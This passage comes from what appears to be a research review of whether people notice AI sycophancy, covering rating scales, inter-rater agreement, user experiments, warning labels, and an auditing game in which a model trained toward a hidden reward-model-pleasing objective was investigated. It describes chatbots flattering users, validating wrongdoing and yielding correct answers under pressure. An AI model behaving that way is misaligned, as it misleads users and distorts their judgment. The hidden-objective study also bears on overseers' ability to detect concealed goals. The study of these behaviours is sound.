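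The participants had some sense of what each speaker would say. When Herbold and colleagues attributed a real answer to a random speaker, participants rated it as less authentic than real answers attributed to the right speaker (*d* = 0.46). ChatGPT's imitations met their expectations better than the speakers' own answers did, most likely because the imitations were more polished. In the side-by-side test, participants found the imitations much more coherent (*d* = 1.04). The real speakers, who had little time to prepare, used phrases such as "I think" far more often. This hedging was a good clue to the real answer, but participants apparently didn't use it.

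A chatbot's authentic answers wouldn't be at the same disadvantage, since they are normally as fluent as its altered ones.

### Recognising a model by its style

A machine writes both the authentic and the altered answer, so telling them apart should be more like telling two models apart than telling a model from a person. There is little evidence on how well people can tell models apart. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when distinguishing two models. If they labelled the texts one by one and without bias, their d′ was between about 0.5 and 1. Their classifier was right 97% of the time when choosing among five models, so the texts contained much more information than the researchers could use.

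AI models have become very good at identifying the source of a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

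It did much worse at naming the exact version. It was right 64% of the time for three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from the models released in 2026. It tended to name an older model from the same company, probably because its training data contained few texts from the newer ones. People may have the same difficulty with altered answers, since a regular user might recognise Claude's general manner without knowing how the latest version normally behaves.

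Desai and colleagues also compiled the features that AI judges associated with each company: hedged claims for GPT models, charitable treatment of opposing views for Claude, and clichés and stacked adjectives for Gemini. People with similar expectations might find extra hedging suspicious in an answer from Claude but normal in one from GPT. A study that used only one model could therefore give a misleading estimate of how noticeable hedging is in general.

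### How much experience helps

Large samples of ordinary readers tend to do badly at spotting AI text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish human news articles from those written by six AI models. But some people do far better than average. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine hired freelancers labeled articles as human or AI-written and explained each decision. In the first round, they read 60 articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

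Four of the freelancers either didn't use AI or didn't use it for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The other five, who often used AI for writing and editing, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and flagged only about 4% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. The two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.03 and 4.39 on a five-point scale.

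The five experienced users went on to read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, even though the researchers tried to disguise some of the AI articles by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human. The group was small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the best performer in an initial trial. Still, all four did well, so the first person's success was probably not luck.

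Some experts did much worse on one model than on another. One who had never used Claude caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles and flagged no human ones. In the round with Claude's articles, the same expert caught only 80% and flagged 30% of the human articles. With the usual correction for perfect scores, the expert's d′ fell from about 3.8 to 1.3. Three other experts who had never used Claude had no such trouble. Another expert caught all of Claude's articles but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because the expert took informality as a sign of a human author.

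The experts looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers often treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. These clues may not help much with altered answers, since the authentic answer usually comes from the same model and has many of the same features. Regular users would have to notice a departure from the model's usual style, a different skill that Russell and colleagues didn't test.

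Knowledge of the subject helps less reliably. In the study by Loth and colleagues, people who reported more expertise judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But two experts did poorly in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns a style of counselling. They labelled as AI 57% of transcripts from one AI therapist (a d′ of about 0.15) and 60% from another (about 0.23), but also 51% of those from human therapists. They were right 56% of the time, when calling every transcript AI would have scored 67%, and they hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.11).

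### Investigating a whole model

People who can question a model have an advantage over those who read finished texts, because they can choose questions that might expose a difference. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive authenticity test with AI judges. Each judge converses with an unknown partner and has to decide whether it is another copy of the judge's own model or a different model imitating it. Both are equally likely.

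Across nine models, the judges relied both on style and on questions about science and logic. Questioning didn't always work. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whether it was exaggerating its "Claude-ness". Gemini said it was, and Claude judged it to be a real Claude because the admission seemed typical of Claude.

In 2025, Anthropic tested a much deeper form of investigation, which it called an auditing game. It trained a model to do whatever the model predicted would score highly with reward models, the automated scorers that companies use in training. This is a kind of sycophancy toward the scorer instead of the user. Four teams of researchers, who didn't know about the hidden objective, had three days to investigate the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team,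 which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The extra access let teams connect odd behaviour to its cause. The model had picked up seemingly unrelated habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A reader who saw one such recipe might take it for a harmless quirk. The teams found a common explanation in the training data, which contained documents describing these habits as ones that reward models score highly. Some teams also used tools that identify concepts in a model's internal activity, which helped them decide what to search for.

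Three days gave the teams time to form a suspicion, test it and try another. The fourth team had just as long, so time alone wasn't enough. But because only one team was in that position, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the training data, the view of the model's internals or the teams' choices. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's behaviour, so the fourth team could have noticed many strange answers and still lost.

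## Tests in which people rate how sycophantic a chatbot is

People may notice when a model flatters someone even if they don't know how it normally answers. Rating studies measure this easier skill, since raters don't have to identify the authentic response.

For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, researchers at the University of Toronto recruited three samples totaling 877 people. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated how much they agreed with a list of statements about the chatbot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers based the initial 30 statements on earlier research and dictionary definitions of sycophancy. In the first study, the chatbots disagreed with users so rarely that the statements about disagreement weren't useful. For the other two studies, the researchers used conversations in which the chatbot was instructed either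 to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them.

The final list has eight statements in three groups, or factors. The groups came from factor analysis, which finds statements people tend to answer alike. These are the average ratings from the second study, of 291 people. "Reversed" statements are scored backwards, so a higher score always means more sycophancy.

| Factor | What participants rated | Sycophantic bots | Challenging bots | Cohen's *d* |
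|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint; disagreed with the user (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively; seemed eager to please; put getting into the user's good graces first | 3.82 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; seemed excited to engage with the user | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.46 |
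| All eight statements | | 4.09 | 2.70 | 2.32 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the whole scale, the difference is 1.39 points and the standard deviation is about 0.60, so *d* is 2.32. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more counts as large. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic bot will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a challenging one about 95% of the time, compared with 71% for a *d* of 0.8. In the third study, which used new participants and conversations, *d* was 1.57, which corresponds to 87%.

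An enthusiastic tone was a much weaker clue to sycophancy than agreement or flattery. The effect size (*d* = 0.46) implies that the sycophantic bot would get the higher excitement rating only 63% of the time, probably because even the challenging bots sounded fairly enthusiastic.

Each participant rated a single conversation, so some of the variation in the ratings comes from people using the scale differently. Someone who read both versions side by side might tell them apart even more reliably.

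However, the contrast was unusually strong because the challenging bots had instructions to push back, which made them easy to tell from a bot that praises the user. The study did not include a chatbot with its normal settings. If such a chatbot scored halfway between the sycophantic and challenging bots, the *d* between it and the sycophantic bot would be about 1.16. The sycophantic bot would then get the higher rating 79% of the time, compared with 95% against the challenging bots. The gap could be even smaller, since models tend to be somewhat sycophantic by default.

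Even the bots instructed to challenge users didn't always seem critical to readers. Readers rated their uncritical agreement at 3.04 in conversations about personal matters, almost exactly the neutral midpoint, and at 2.39 in conversations about moral questions.

Readers who saw more obsequiousness in the chatbot trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was essentially unrelated to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). Because the first two relationships ran in opposite directions, the overall sycophancy score was almost unrelated to trust. As with the LinkedIn posts, trust ratings alone would not have shown what readers noticed.

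Questions about sincerity would also have been a poor substitute. The first list included statements about whether the chatbot seemed sincere and natural, but the answers were not consistently related to the rest of the scale, so the researchers dropped those statements. In tests where people pick the authentic answer, if participants take "authentic" to mean "sincere", their choices may have little to do with how sycophantic the answers are.

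### Ratings of a chatbot people have used themselves

Ratings can also serve as a manipulation check, often with the users themselves as raters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made three chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic one to affirm the user's views. For the neutral one, a second pass through the model removed any validating language from each reply. The challenging one had a hidden earlier exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws in their reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone and format.

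In the longest of their studies, 1,364 people either used one of these three chatbots for three weeks or were in a comparison group without one. The chatbot users were due to have 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, they rated how much their chatbot had validated them, both openly and subtly, and how much it had challenged them. The researchers subtracted the challenge rating from the validation rating, and the resulting scores differed between the chatbots as intended.

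This shows that people can describe the manner of a chatbot they have used, even if they have never seen the alternatives. The check didn't measure whether they thought the validation was warranted. A user who believes they were right to end a friendship may rate the chatbot as highly validating and also think it judged the matter correctly.

The difference appears much smaller when the comparison chatbot is neutral, as in a shorter study by Ibrahim and colleagues. After one conversation, 391 people rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher on esteem support, which covers validation and recognition of the user's strengths (*d* = 0.73). By the same calculation as before, it would get the higher rating about 70% of the time. The two chatbots scored almost the same for practical information and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07). These people were rating their own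 conversations on different questions, so the neutral comparison can't be the whole reason for the gap between 70% and 95%.

The neutral chatbot was also altered. The researchers added the second pass because they consider ordinary models biased towards sycophancy. A user moving from the default GPT-4o to the sycophantic version would presumably have noticed less of a change.

### How far raters agree with one another

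A large difference between group averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa has the same form as the correction for guessing in a forced-choice test, except that the chance level depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two readers each call three of the same ten answers sycophantic, and two of their three choices match. They then agree on eight of the ten answers. Two people who each applied the label at random 30% of the time would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of answers on average. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52.

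Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by using the share of rater pairs that agree on each answer. Suppose a third reader joins the first two and also calls three answers sycophantic. All three agree on six answers and split two against one on the other four. A unanimous answer counts as 1 and a split one as 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average is 0.73, chance agreement is still 0.58, and kappa is 0.37.

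*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle both images and text, follows a common convention for labelling these values: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

By this standard, the Gemini panel's agreement in *The Granularity Gap* was moderate for the yes-or-no verdict (0.58) and barely "fair" for severity (0.21). The 0.58 average leaves out one pair of raters because one of them gave the same label to all 18 responses they both rated. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52. For the responses that all five people rated, Fleiss' kappa was 0.31. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.71, but the author withdrew that figure after failing to reproduce it. It seems to have come from three raters and 18 responses, after the removal of a fourth rater who agreed with nobody.

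The low kappa for severity, 0.21, may understate how well people agree. It appears to be an ordinary kappa, which treats scores of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 1 and 5. A weighted kappa, which *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses for its own raters, gives partial credit for near misses. The author also deliberately chose hard cases, using responses that an AI judge had scored inconsistently. People would probably agree more often about a random selection, and much more often about the extreme conversations in the Toronto study.

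The same panel's results show why percentage agreement can mislead. The raters' combined verdict was that only 9 of the 73 responses were sycophantic. The AI judge flagged six of those nine and nothing else, so it agreed with the panel on 70 responses, or 96%. But a judge that rated every response as not sycophantic would have agreed on 88%. The AI judge's kappa is 0.78, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.00 because so few responses were sycophantic.

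The panel's tendency to treat a refusal as the opposite of flattery is harder to dismiss. The panel's scores for sycophancy and compliance had a correlation of 0.71, while the AI judge's scores for the same responses were almost unrelated (0.07). One possible reason is that many of the prompts demanded praise or approval, so refusing meant not pleasing the user. If so, the raters were applying a sensible everyday meaning of sycophancy. But compliance accounts for only about half the variation in the panel's sycophancy scores, and people did sometimes spot flattery inside a refusal. When a user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office, Gemini replied that it could "absolutely validate the spirit" of the protest. The AI judge classed this reply as a refusal, but the human score for sycophancy was 5 out of 5.

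Other panels have shown somewhat better agreement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labelled 48 exchanges as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Pairs of raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.67. They agreed 80.6% of the time on whether the user had given the model a cue to defer to, but alpha was only 0.46. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people labelled each of 300 responses and agreed 75.2% of the time on average. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common, and less if one was much more common.

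Moderate agreement is normal when people sort texts by meaning. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 social-science studies of concepts such as negative campaigning. Agreement between coders (alpha) averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where it was highest and 0.28 in the other seven. Judging sycophancy is therefore not unusually hard, but if a researcher relies on one or two raters, other raters might well assign different labels.

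### Whether researchers ask people at all

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, argue that researchers have mostly not asked people to rate sycophancy. They reviewed the main ways of measuring it, such as telling the model about a user's background or asking it "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the measures recorded how people perceive the answers. The only study in their sample to use crowdworkers had them assess the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues say that because sycophancy means trying to win human approval, researchers who haven't measured human perception should use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias".

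They are right that an automated score can't measure what people notice, but their proposal to define sycophancy by perception is less convincing. If a model drops a correct medical answer because the user objects, the harm doesn't depend on anyone seeing the change as sycophantic. That definition would also exclude sycophancy that people miss, which a detection study needs to find.

Studies now use human raters more often, but many of these raters are the researchers themselves. All the raters in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* were among its authors, as were two of the three in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The panel for *The Granularity Gap* consisted of the author, three family members and one other person the author knew. Such raters can check whether an automated judge applies a definition properly, but they can't show what an ordinary user would notice,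 because they know the definition and have usually read many examples. The Toronto samples are better evidence of what ordinary users notice, because the participants had no connection to the project and weren't taught what sycophancy is.

### Mild sycophancy and people's own conversations

Outside readers can clearly see strong sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. It is less certain whether they can see a slight increase over a model's normal level. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people discuss economic and social decisions with either a default chatbot or a more sycophantic version. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Research assistants rated the transcripts, and their ratings closely tracked automated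 measures of sycophancy, even among conversations with the same version. This suggests that careful readers can detect differences of degree, at least when rating sycophancy is their job.

Users' ratings of their own conversations are quite different. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The versions differed clearly on benchmarks. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the default, 45% for the mild version and 9% for the strong one. The default accepted the user's framing of a problem 50% of the time, compared with 59% for the mild version and 72% for the strong one.

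Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but gave the default and the two sycophantic versions similar ratings. On a five-point scale for respect, the default scored 0.78 points above the accuracy-first version, and the two sycophantic versions scored 0.71 and 0.81 points above it.

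The users may still have noticed the sycophancy. Naveed and Fain asked them about respect, trust and satisfaction, not about flattery or excessive agreement, and the Toronto results show that trust ratings can reveal little about perceived sycophancy. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences. The strong version's worst fault was giving way under pressure, which would have shown up only if a user had argued for something false.

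Users are probably worse judges of sycophancy than outsiders. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* raises the possibility that people who think their own view makes sense will mistake agreement for a fair assessment. Even plainly insincere flattery can also win people over. Participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) largely failed to notice sycophancy in their own sessions. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, whereas the Toronto readers trusted an obsequious one less.

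These studies differ in their chatbots, topics and questions, so they only suggest a difference between users and outsiders. A direct test would have users rate their own conversations on the eight statements, then have strangers rate the same transcripts. Including a chatbot under its normal settings could also show how much extra sycophancy it takes to change each group's ratings.

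## Conversations with sycophantic chatbots: what users notice unprompted

In everyday use, people notice sycophancy only if a reply strikes them as odd, since nobody asks them to rate statements about flattery. Researchers approximate this by letting people use a chatbot without mentioning sycophancy, then questioning them afterwards. Most of the questions are about trust, quality or fairness, and someone who noticed the chatbot agreeing too readily could still answer them favourably. One small experiment asked about differences directly.

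### Two chatbots and a debugging task

For *Invisible Saboteurs*, researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two programs, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot each time. Before using the chatbot, they wrote down what they thought was wrong, which gave a sycophantic chatbot some misconceptions to agree with.

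Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received another model's guess at the student's misconceptions, but only the high-sycophancy chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. In a check using questions that contained a misconception, an LLM judge found this chatbot more validating than the other 90% of the time and more accurate only 23% of the time. On open-ended questions, such as what a particular setting does, the judge found no reliable difference, so students had little to notice until they voiced a mistaken idea.

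The researchers scored each repaired program from 0% (no better than the faulty version) to 100% (as good as a version with all the mistakes fixed). Students averaged 49.3% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one. The 4.8% average was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

After both tasks, an interviewer asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots.

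| What students reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A difference related to sycophancy: agreeableness (3), reinforcing their ideas (2) or not offering alternatives (2) | 7 | 29% |
| Some other difference: depth of explanation (3), formatting (1) or tone (1) | 5 | 21% |
| No difference | 12 | 50% |

The paper's headline figure of 71% is the share of students who didn't notice the sycophancy (17 of 24), combining the last two rows. The introduction wrongly gives it as the share who detected no differences at all, which was half the group. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the 29% who did notice runs from 15% to 49%.

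The categories are also not clear-cut. Some students noticed a difference but blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot hadn't offered alternatives because their own questions weren't open-ended, and another thought their questions were uninformed. The researchers apparently counted both as having noticed no difference. Many students said at first that the chatbots were the same, then came up with differences when the interviewer pressed them, so a more persistent interviewer might have recorded a higher figure.

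On the other hand, some students might have described one chatbot as more agreeable even if the two had been identical. The experiment had no group that used the same chatbot twice, so it gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and calculating the students' sensitivity requires both.

Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic seems to have barely helped students notice it. Twelve students said chatbots they used in everyday life had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Four of these twelve identified the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. Students who used AI heavily were no more likely to notice it, although the sycophantic chatbot harmed their understanding of the task less.

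Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, and with it they felt more engaged and thought their program had improved more. But these were three of eight comparisons, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

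The students had only a short time with each chatbot, so regular users may notice more. But the contrast between the chatbots was probably greater than in everyday use, because the list of likely misconceptions made the low-sycophancy chatbot unusually quick to correct mistakes.

Some people notice sycophancy without a researcher asking them about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users described losing faith in their own work after realising that their confidence came from flattery. These discussions can't show how often users notice sycophancy, because people who never noticed it had no reason to post.

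### Why equal objectivity ratings are weak evidence

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three much larger experiments, with 2,405 people across them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the person in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read either a sycophantic reply that endorsed the behaviour or a critical reply that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

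This table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic groups' ratings were on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
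| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The replies affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, as well as their ratings. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

The sycophantic chatbot in the live chat endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so in that respect it resembled an ordinary chatbot more than the critical one did. Participants who accepted its replies without suspicion may have been reacting as they would to any chatbot.

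HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that people had trouble telling when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence is that participants rated the sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective. The main article doesn't give the two average ratings, so it is unclear how closely they matched.

Even if the average objectivity ratings were identical, participants could have noticed which side the AI was on. The critical replies weren't neutral, since they told people they had behaved badly. Some participants may have found these replies unfair, while others may have seen that the sycophantic replies were biased in their favour. Both groups would then give low ratings, and the averages would match. The researchers had considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

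Tone could also have made the ratings more similar. The experiment that measured objectivity used only the machine-like versions of the replies, and people may rate any impersonal reply as objective, whichever side it takes.

The sycophantic reply may also have changed people's minds before they judged it. Someone who now believes they were in the right will naturally think a reply saying so was fair. In the same experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. Seeing the adviser as objective may have made them easier to influence, or being influenced more may have led them to rate it as more objective.

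Participants frequently described sycophantic models, in their own words, as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These comments are better evidence that they missed the sycophancy, but not conclusive, because participants may have noticed the agreement and thought it was deserved.

It is hard to tell from a single conversation whether a chatbot took the user's side more than the facts justified. An earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* points out that personal questions have no correct answer to compare a reply with. A sycophantic reply can even contradict what the user says. If someone says "I think I did something wrong," the chatbot can tell them what they hoped to hear by assuring them that they didn't.

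### Bias is easier to see in a chatbot that disagrees

People seem to notice bias much more when it goes against them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants could evidently tell whether a chatbot agreed with them.

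This differs from the equal objectivity ratings in the experiments about personal conflicts. One possible reason is that Rathje and colleagues used political topics, on which people may expect an opponent to be biased. Another is that the disagreeable chatbots argued against participants' beliefs in a conversation, whereas participants in the objectivity experiment only read a reply about an imagined quarrel.

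Naveed and Fain found a similar asymmetry in their policy discussions, where only the accuracy-first version's ratings stood out from those of the other three. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default.

On one measure, the default version was already as flattering as the versions instructed to flatter, so users had little difference to notice in that respect. The researchers tested how each version's feedback on a piece of writing changed when the user said they liked the piece. Excluding ties, an LLM judge rated the feedback more positive with that remark in 94.7% of comparisons for the default, 91.6% for the mildly sycophantic version, 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic one and 65.2% for the accuracy-first version.

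The accuracy-first version also had instructions to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and correct mistakes directly, so users may have objected to its manner rather than its independence. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two.

The conversations may have affected how sure people were of their views. Confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. This difference was statistically significant, but the comparison of all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The versions didn't differ reliably in how often people changed their opinions.

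In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four chatbot versions. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but their final emails were no better. The researchers didn't report what these participants thought of the chatbot. The accuracy-first group may have added more because the feedback pointed out more problems, without forming any opinion about its honesty.

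### Praise gives a chatbot away more easily than agreement

Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied how friendly a chatbot was and whether it aligned its answers with the user's opinions, in a study described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026). Aligning with the user made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but made a less friendly one seem more authentic and increased trust. In their comments, users tended to see the alignment as confirmation of their opinions, not as manipulation.

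"Authentic" here means genuine, and participants weren't trying to identify a model's normal answer. Still, the result suggests why sycophantic agreement is hard to notice on its own. A chatbot that adopts someone's opinion looks eager to please if it also compliments them, but a more reserved chatbot can appear to have reached the same opinion independently. The readers in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* likewise trusted an obsequious chatbot less but didn't hold uncritical agreement against it.

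People who rely on tone can miss sycophancy. Three of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* said they associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with unreliable answers, and one of them would have preferred a rude chatbot. None of the three recognised the sycophancy in the experiment. The researchers had designed the two chatbots to differ in how much they agreed with users but to be similar in sentiment, so tone was little help in telling them apart.

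An earlier trust experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) by María Victoria Carro, produced the opposite result to the experiments on personal conflicts. Its 100 participants answered factual questions using either a deliberately sycophantic GPT or standard ChatGPT. Those with the sycophantic GPT trusted it less, both in what they reported and in how they used it. The task probably explains much of the difference, because people can look up a factual answer but not whether they owe a friend an apology. Participants may have lost trust because they saw errors, without recognising the sycophancy.

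### What a warning changes

If users miss sycophancy because they aren't looking for it, a warning should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

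- **Basic:** a statement that the chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Sycophancy:** a warning that the chatbot may agree with and validate users even when they are wrong.
- **Impact:** the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the other two in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with 95% confidence intervals for the measures of influence.

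| Measure | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Moral trust (belief in the chatbot's integrity) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both labels significantly reduced perceived objectivity and trust. Neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

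The evidence for this gap is weaker than the headline suggests. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. The researchers had decided before the experiment to conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. For these two labels, only the impact label's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets that standard, and the other three results don't rule out a small benefit.

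Comparing the labels' effects with those of sycophancy itself gives a stronger argument for the gap. In the live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the sycophantic chatbot raised moral trust by roughly 0.3 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by roughly 0.6, judging by the published confidence intervals. A warning would therefore cancel more than half of the extra trust but only about a seventh of the extra conviction, or about a third at the most favourable end of the interval. These figures are rough because the two experiments had different participants, but they suggest that a warning leaves most of sycophancy's influence on people's judgment in place.

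The warning labels lowered objectivity ratings, but people may not have become better at detecting sycophancy. Everyone in the warning experiment used the same sycophantic chatbot, and the labels might have lowered ratings of a critical chatbot just as much. In that case, the labels would have made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart (in signal detection terms, a change in response bias rather than sensitivity). To find out, researchers would need to show the labels to users of both kinds of chatbot.

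Warnings can work better against AI that tries to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that general warnings reduced the AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by 45.9% (95% confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%) in two experiments with 3,208 people. In the second experiment, a general and a more specific warning had similar effects, although each was only borderline significant on its own.

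Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study in which warning labels failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions, so politics alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that people who distrust a persuasive chatbot can fall back on the opinion they already held. That doesn't work against a sycophantic chatbot, which has been reinforcing that opinion.

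### Why noticing may not protect people

The sycophantic replies about personal conflicts were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who recognises the bias and discounts the reassurance still has to work out how the other person might see the quarrel, and the user's own account may be one-sided.

The debugging experiment shows the same difficulty in a task with right answers. One of the seven students who noticed the sycophancy said that people who know a field well can easily spot wrong information, but that in this task they couldn't really tell. Another had followed the sycophantic chatbot through several rounds of irrelevant code and admitted to simply following a chatbot when lost. These students noticed that the chatbot was agreeable, but couldn't tell from that which of its suggestions were wrong. Some may also have noticed this agreeableness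 only afterwards, when they could compare the two chatbots.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood and cared for. Neither warning label significantly reduced those feelings. In the longer, three-week study, they found that users valued sycophantic AI for its ease and for making them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. A low opinion of the advice may therefore do little to make the conversation less appealing.

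A user can also accept that chatbots flatter people but assume that only other people fall for it, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the experiments about personal conflicts, told reporters that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. A general warning about AI may do little to make them aware of this.

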